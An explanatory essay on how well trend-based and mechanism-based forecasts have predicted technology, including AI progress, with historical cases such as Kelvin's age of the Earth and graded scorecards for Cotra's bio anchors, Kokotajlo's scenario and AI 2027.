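Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, which means improving society's ability to cope with unforeseen developments, for example by strengthening computer security. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands because they think this would concentrate power and make society more fragile. They also reject policies based on estimated probabilities of an AI catastrophe. In their view, a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events or a precise model, and neither exists here.

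The AI Futures Project replies that people disagree about the risk of nuclear war too, yet still prepare for it. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts of a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16 to 40 percent. The group also recalls early March 2020, when some people extended the curve of covid-19 cases and expected a pandemic, while others thought very bad outcomes were rare and the assumptions were unproven. It concludes that people should act on their best guess instead of treating uncertainty as safety. One example chosen in hindsight is weak evidence, and the group itself mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910 as a possible counterexample.

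*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on, and neither do people judging the risks of AI. When doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to use rough estimates. The essay also considers the objection, known as *Pascal's mugging*, that a tiny chance of a large enough disaster could justify forbidding almost anything. It replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

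Whether a precaution is worth its cost can depend on allowing for model error. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and, if explosive change comes, has an even chance of preventing a loss of $200 billion. If the chance of explosive change is 0.1 percent, the safeguard's expected benefit is $100 million. Allowing for model error raises that chance to 1.1 percent and the benefit to $1.1 billion, just enough to justify the cost. But this assumes a 20 percent chance of explosive change if the model is wrong, which is uncertain. If that figure were 2 percent, the benefit would be about $200 million. An equally effective safeguard that cost $50 million would be worthwhile in all three cases.

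Precautions that require little sacrifice are therefore easier to agree on. In the joint statement, both groups supported independent audits of AI developers, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

They disagree more about measures that depend on how much time there is to respond. The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading AI widely would make it easier to deal with surprises. It points out that a government can tighten financial sanctions more easily when there are a few large banks than when there are thousands of cryptocurrencies. Resilience also works best if problems appear gradually enough for people to notice and adapt, so both groups want governments to watch for any company whose AI is improving rapidly in secret.

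## How both kinds of forecast have fared

People who must act before the answer is known can at least check how accurate each kind of forecast has been. The longest record comes from other sciences and technologies. The record on AI covers only a few years, but forecasters have begun to grade it.

### Sound physics with a false premise

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out the age of the Earth from its heat. He assumed that the planet had started at about 3,900°C all the way through and had cooled ever since as a solid ball. At first the temperature in such a ball rises very steeply just below the surface, and the slope becomes gentler as the cooling reaches deeper. Measurements underground showed that rock became about 1°C warmer with every 27 metres of depth. If T is the starting temperature, G is that slope and κ (kappa) is the rate at which heat spreads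 through rock, the age is:

t = T² / (πκG²)

Kelvin's calculation put the Earth's age at about 98 million years. He allowed for anything from 20 to 400 million, and later narrowed the range to 20 to 40 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

The equation was correct, but the Earth is not a rigid ball. In a rigid ball, only the outer hundred kilometres or so would cool in 98 million years, so the heat stored below plays no part. In 1895 John Perry, Kelvin's former assistant, showed that if the deep interior carried heat more easily, for example by flowing very slowly, heat from far below would keep replacing what the surface lost. The slope would then stay steep for much longer, and the Earth could be two to three billion years old. Perry looked for a flaw because geologists had separate evidence that the Earth was much older than Kelvin thought.

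Kelvin had also assumed that nothing inside the Earth was producing new heat. England, Molnar and Richter (2007) argue in *John Perry's Neglected Critique of Kelvin's Age for the Earth* that radioactive heat would barely have changed his answer if the interior had been rigid, since most of that heat would never have reached the surface. People still usually blame his mistake on his not knowing about radioactivity, which physicists discovered in 1896.

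In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Physicists at his laboratory had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released dozens of times as much energy as the proton had carried, but at best about one proton in a hundred million split an atom. The machine therefore used millions of times more energy than the atoms released.

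Rutherford was right about that method. Within weeks the physicist Leo Szilard thought of another, the chain reaction, which doesn't require accelerating particles. Fermi's reactor in Chicago used it nine years later.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected a growing population to make raw materials scarce. In 1980 he and two colleagues bet the economist Julian Simon that $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten would cost more in ten years, after adjusting for inflation. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over that decade, but the metals lost over half their value, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. He had underestimated how people respond to high prices. Mining companies opened new mines, telephone companies replaced copper wire with glass fibre, and manufacturers used aluminium instead of tin.

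Simon was also lucky, because metal prices were unusually high in 1980. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski found in *Luck or Skill?* (2010) that Ehrlich would have won most of the ten-year bets he could have made since 1900. Simon's win is therefore poor evidence that metals always get cheaper, though it is still good evidence that population can grow without causing a shortage.

In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines. Inventors have kept proposing them since, and none has worked. The conservation of energy, which physicists formulated in the 1840s, applies to every machine, including those nobody has thought of yet, whereas Rutherford's argument applied only to the one method he knew. By this standard, the Landauer limit on erasing information is a reliable guide to the future. The claim that a drug needs a four-year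 trial is less reliable, because it depends on how researchers test drugs today.

Someone reasoning from a mechanism can also predict the right effect but the wrong date. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 to 6°C, a little above the 2.5 to 4°C that climate scientists now consider likely. But he expected the increase to take thousands of years, because he assumed people would keep burning coal at the 1890s rate. Carbon dioxide has already risen by about half since the Industrial Revolution. Arrhenius understood how the gas traps heat, but the date also depended on how much coal and oil people would burn.

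### Trends that broke

One of the best-known failures of extrapolation reached its due date three weeks ago. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. On this curve, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, and the population becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The date was uncertain by about five years either way. It was also von Foerster's birthday, so he was presumably not entirely serious.

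| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For more than 30 years, the actual population was slightly ahead of the curve. But its growth rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 percent a year, and by 1990 it was about 1.7 percent, below the 2.7 percent the curve required. Someone who followed the growth rate could have seen the trend breaking about 25 years before the break showed in the total.

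The curve had a plausible mechanism. More people make more inventions, which let the world feed more people. This loop depended on parents having more children as food and income grew. But parents chose smaller families as fewer children died, girls stayed in school longer, and contraception spread. The average number of births per woman fell from about five to a little over two.

A forecaster could have predicted from biology alone that the curve would eventually fail. To stay on it, the population would have had to be growing by more than 30 percent a year by 2024. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so each would have needed to have more than one baby a year. This calculation gives the latest date the trend could have broken, but it broke more than half a century earlier, for a reason unrelated to how many children women can bear.

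Forecasters were at first too doubtful about nuclear power and later too confident. American electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year for decades, doubling every ten years. In the early 1970s officials assumed this growth would continue and expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had just over 100 that year. Demand grew more slowly after energy prices rose in 1973, and reactors became much slower and more expensive to build.

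### How often technological trends jump

A single famous break is weak evidence of how often trends break. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to count cases in which technology suddenly moved far ahead of its trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends from 21 case studies and measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. A *moderate* jump is worth 10 to 100 years, and a *large* one at least 100. Twenty of the trends had at least one moderate or large jump, and 15 had a large one.

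Some of these jumps depend on how researchers draw the earlier trend, so the group also looked for *robust* jumps, which clearly depart from that trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that were both large and robust among the 37 trends studied by then. They include the atomic bomb, the transatlantic telegraph cable and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858.

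A large advance in what engineers can build need not have an equally large effect on the world. The *Great Eastern*, for example, failed as a passenger liner, and nobody built a longer ship until 1899 because few customers needed one. But it was large enough to carry the whole of the telegraph cable that finally linked Europe and America in 1866.

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers started from about ninety suggestions of inventions that might have caused a jump, so the counts are not an estimate of how often an ordinary technology jumps. If 15 of 1,000 trends had jumped, and people suggested those 15 along with 23 others, the sample would show jumps in 39 percent of trends when the true share was 1.5 percent. AI Impacts (2015) therefore describes its findings as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*,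 a separate review of 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12 and includes a guess that about four, or 8 percent of the 50, would meet the standard for large and robust jumps, compared with 32 percent of trends in AI Impacts' study.

The definition also makes a jump much harder to find in a fast-moving field. If a quantity grows by 1 percent a year, a sudden tenfold rise equals 231 years of progress. If it doubles every year, the same rise equals a little over three years, and only a thousandfold rise would count as even a moderate discontinuity. AI could therefore change the world abruptly without any jump that AI Impacts would count.

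The cases of Kelvin, Rutherford and Ehrlich have the same selection problem. People remember them because eminent scientists were wrong, but rarely record routine successes, such as a bridge that stood as its engineers had calculated or a trend that continued for another year as forecast.

### A date from the brain

The most detailed early forecast of advanced AI used both a comparison with the brain and several trends. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, starting from estimates of how much computation a brain does. Cotra then projected spending, chip prices and the efficiency of algorithms to estimate when a developer could afford that training, and arrived at a range of dates centred on the 2050s.

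Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of the premises of Cotra's forecast were impressively accurate, but that its date was about twenty years too late. Spending and chip prices were roughly as Cotra expected. The main error was in algorithms, which the forecast assumed would improve by 30 percent a year, based mainly on one paper, but which actually improved by about 200 percent a year.

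A simplified example shows how much the assumed rate of algorithmic progress can change a forecast. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ calculations. Suppose human-level AI needed a billion times as much, and that spending and better chips together doubled the available computing power every year. If algorithms improve by 30 percent a year, developers reach the target in about 22 years. If algorithms improve by 200 percent a year, they reach it in less than 12.

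By 2022, Cotra had already moved the central date to 2040. The verdict of "twenty years too late" is based on what people now expect, since nobody has yet built an AI that everyone accepts as human-level. The comparison with the brain is therefore still untested, but one of the trends, measured from too little data, has failed.

### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo for Asterisk, the editor Clara Collier (2026) points out that he foresaw training runs costing over $100 million, American limits on chip sales to China, and a shift in 2025 from making models bigger to letting them work for longer before they answer. He also predicted that AI assistants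 would arrive in 2026.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 of Daniel Kokotajlo's predictions and found 19 correct, nine partly correct or ambiguous, and seven wrong. His accuracy fell with time. Seven of nine predictions for 2022 were correct, compared with five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024.

He forecast the growth in model size and spending by extending trends that Cotra had studied, but he predicted agents by asking what engineers would do next. They could turn a model that predicts text into a chatbot, let the chatbot write notes to itself while it works on a problem, and then have several copies divide up a task and check each other. This was reasoning from a mechanism, although the mechanism concerned how developers improve AI rather than how the world responds to it.

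His worst predictions were about politics. He expected a flood of AI propaganda from 2024, and separate sets of technology for American liberals and conservatives by 2026. Neither happened on nearly that scale. He used to think governments and parties had just been slow to use the tools, but told Collier he was no longer sure. Technology companies had also stopped taking sides in the way he had expected. Collier suggested that it is hard to change people's core political beliefs, and that developers find it hard to give a model a partisan slant because most models learn from similar texts.

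Kokotajlo accepts that he was probably wrong about propaganda, but he rejects the idea that he exaggerated how quickly AI would spread. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, when the real number was over a billion, and he predicted that AI would not yet have raised economic growth. But he expected companies to build chip factories much faster than they did, and a chip shortage that he thought would ease in 2024 got worse.

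He could have caught another mistake with simple arithmetic. He thought AI assistants would play video games with their users, because developers already knew how to train AI on games. He had not worked out the cost of processing video, or how little extra revenue the feature would bring in.

### Forecasters' tests and real ones

The 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and experts failed to agree about economic growth also produced the first large set of graded predictions. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities participants had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

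| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the experts would have given the whole set a probability about 65 times as high as the superforecasters did. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so it is safer to treat them as one surprise. On that view, the experts gave it a probability about three times as high, and both groups were still too pessimistic.

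The participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured 10,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost far more than either group predicted. Like chip factories, these technologies depend on building and running expensive equipment.

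Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend, and even the median of everyone's answers did not clearly beat it. The institute notes that the questions somewhat favored extrapolation, because many concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. It also found no relation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views about the risk of human extinction, so the scores do not settle who is right about the longer term.

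Forecasters who followed AI closely did much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected AI to outperform human workers at every task within 15 years. Cotra came third. The table compares the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results.

| Quantity | Median forecast | Result |
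|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; a score of 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who consider technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

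The forecasts for the tests were mostly close, with errors in both directions. The forecasts for revenue and public concern were much further off. Many respondents assumed revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. They also started from a figure several months old, though even from the right figure, threefold growth would have reached only about $19 billion. Public concern hardly rose, so the median forecast was more than three times too high.

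FrontierMath also shows how soon a trend in test scores can reach its limit. The best score was 2 percent when the survey opened and 40.7 percent about a year later. A rise of nearly 39 points a year could continue for only about another year and a half, because no score can exceed 100 percent. People who had expected AI to improve rapidly at mathematics were right, but once a test is nearly solved, measuring further progress requires harder problems.

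### Grading AI 2027

AI Futures Project has twice graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. If something takes six months in the scenario and nine in reality, the pace is two thirds. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put the overall pace at about 65 percent and judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

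The scenario predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the company reached a value of $500 billion in October rather than June. Agents that act as personal assistants appeared but struggled to attract users, as predicted. Competition was closer than predicted, with the leading American company at most about two months ahead of its rivals instead of three to nine.

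The graders reached 65 percent by averaging the predictions within each category and then averaging the categories. Counting every prediction equally gives 75 percent, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. In a discussion published by Second Thoughts, the forecasters said that the low score for how much AI speeds up software research came mostly from a lower estimate of the speedup at the beginning.

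In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) thought that by August 2026 progress was running at between 70 and 90 percent of the predicted pace. They left out some of the older predictions, so the rise from 65 percent does not by itself mean that progress had sped up. They considered the part of the story about early 2026, in which AI takes over much of the coding, very accurate. The part about the middle of the year was wrong, since they saw no sign that China's government had merged the country's AI projects or given priority to buying computing power for them. Their largest numerical error was about public attention, measured by a survey that showed no rise in concern about AI.

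The next surprise was that progress was faster than forecast. After METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI had sped up progress there to about 1.7 times its past rate, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had forecast. Less than three months before, the chance of such an acceleration had been under 4 percent even in their most aggressive model.

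Either something unlikely had happened, Lifland and his co-authors' model was wrong, or METR's very uncertain estimate was too high. They mostly blamed their model, and all of them now expect AI to be able to replace a leading company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance at less than 50 percent.

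Their forecasts had already moved a great deal. They pushed their dates back over 2025. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can fully replace a company's programmers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August he had moved it to November 2027. Forecasters should respond to evidence, but a two-year shift in eight months shows that the date was never known very precisely.

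Another scenario based on trends has a similar record. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who predicted human-level AI by 2027. It finds three of eight claims on track, one wrong, and four still open because their dates have not arrived. AI revenue was well behind Aschenbrenner's figure of about $100 billion a year, but it had grown much faster than the 421 survey respondents expected.

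### Capabilities, buildings and people

Narayanan and Kapoor's view that capabilities are easier to predict than social effects suggests relying on trends to forecast what AI will be able to do and on mechanisms to forecast what it will do to society. The evidence for relying on trends is strongest over periods of a year or two, when people extend good measurements of a particular skill. It is weaker over longer periods, as Cotra's forecast shows, and the acceleration at Anthropic surprised even people who expected one. Ordinary yearly predictions about AI also fail often. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

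Forecasters who relied on trends did make larger errors about society, but change was not always slower than they expected. They predicted too much propaganda, public concern and government action, and mostly too little revenue and too few users. People can pay for a chatbot the day they hear of it, whereas governments have to agree on a plan and voters have to start caring. The speed of an effect therefore seems to depend on how many people have to act together. Narayanan and Kapoor argue something close to this, but their expectation of slow adoption would not have led anyone to predict that revenue would nearly quintuple in a year.

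Reasoning from known mechanisms has its clearest success in forecasting things that people have to build. Kokotajlo expected chip factories too soon, and the tournament's participants overestimated carbon capture and cheap hydrogen. In each case, someone who asked how long such plants take to finance, build and get working would probably have forecast a later date.

Mechanism-based forecasts of social effects are harder to judge, because people who reason from mechanisms have made few dated predictions. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's social effects over three to five years are "anyone's guess". When the AI 2027 forecasters asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025. In spring 2026, that still looked right for the economy as a whole, with ordinary growth and unemployment, but it already looked wrong for mathematicians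 and programmers. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not far outperform trained human forecasters, which has held so far.

These results rest on very few cases. If a grader marked six predictions about technology and six about social effects, they might find five of the technology predictions correct and two of the social ones. Even if both kinds were equally easy to predict, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time. The real cases are even weaker evidence because they are not independent. Kokotajlo wrote one of the scenarios and led work on the other, his colleagues helped analyse the survey, and nearly every result depends on the same few years of progress in language models.

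The tournament will provide a better test in 2030, when its next questions can be settled. They cover AI's abilities, but also the share of people in rich countries who are in the labour force and the share of the American economy that comes from software. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that human-level AI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and the experts 9 percent.
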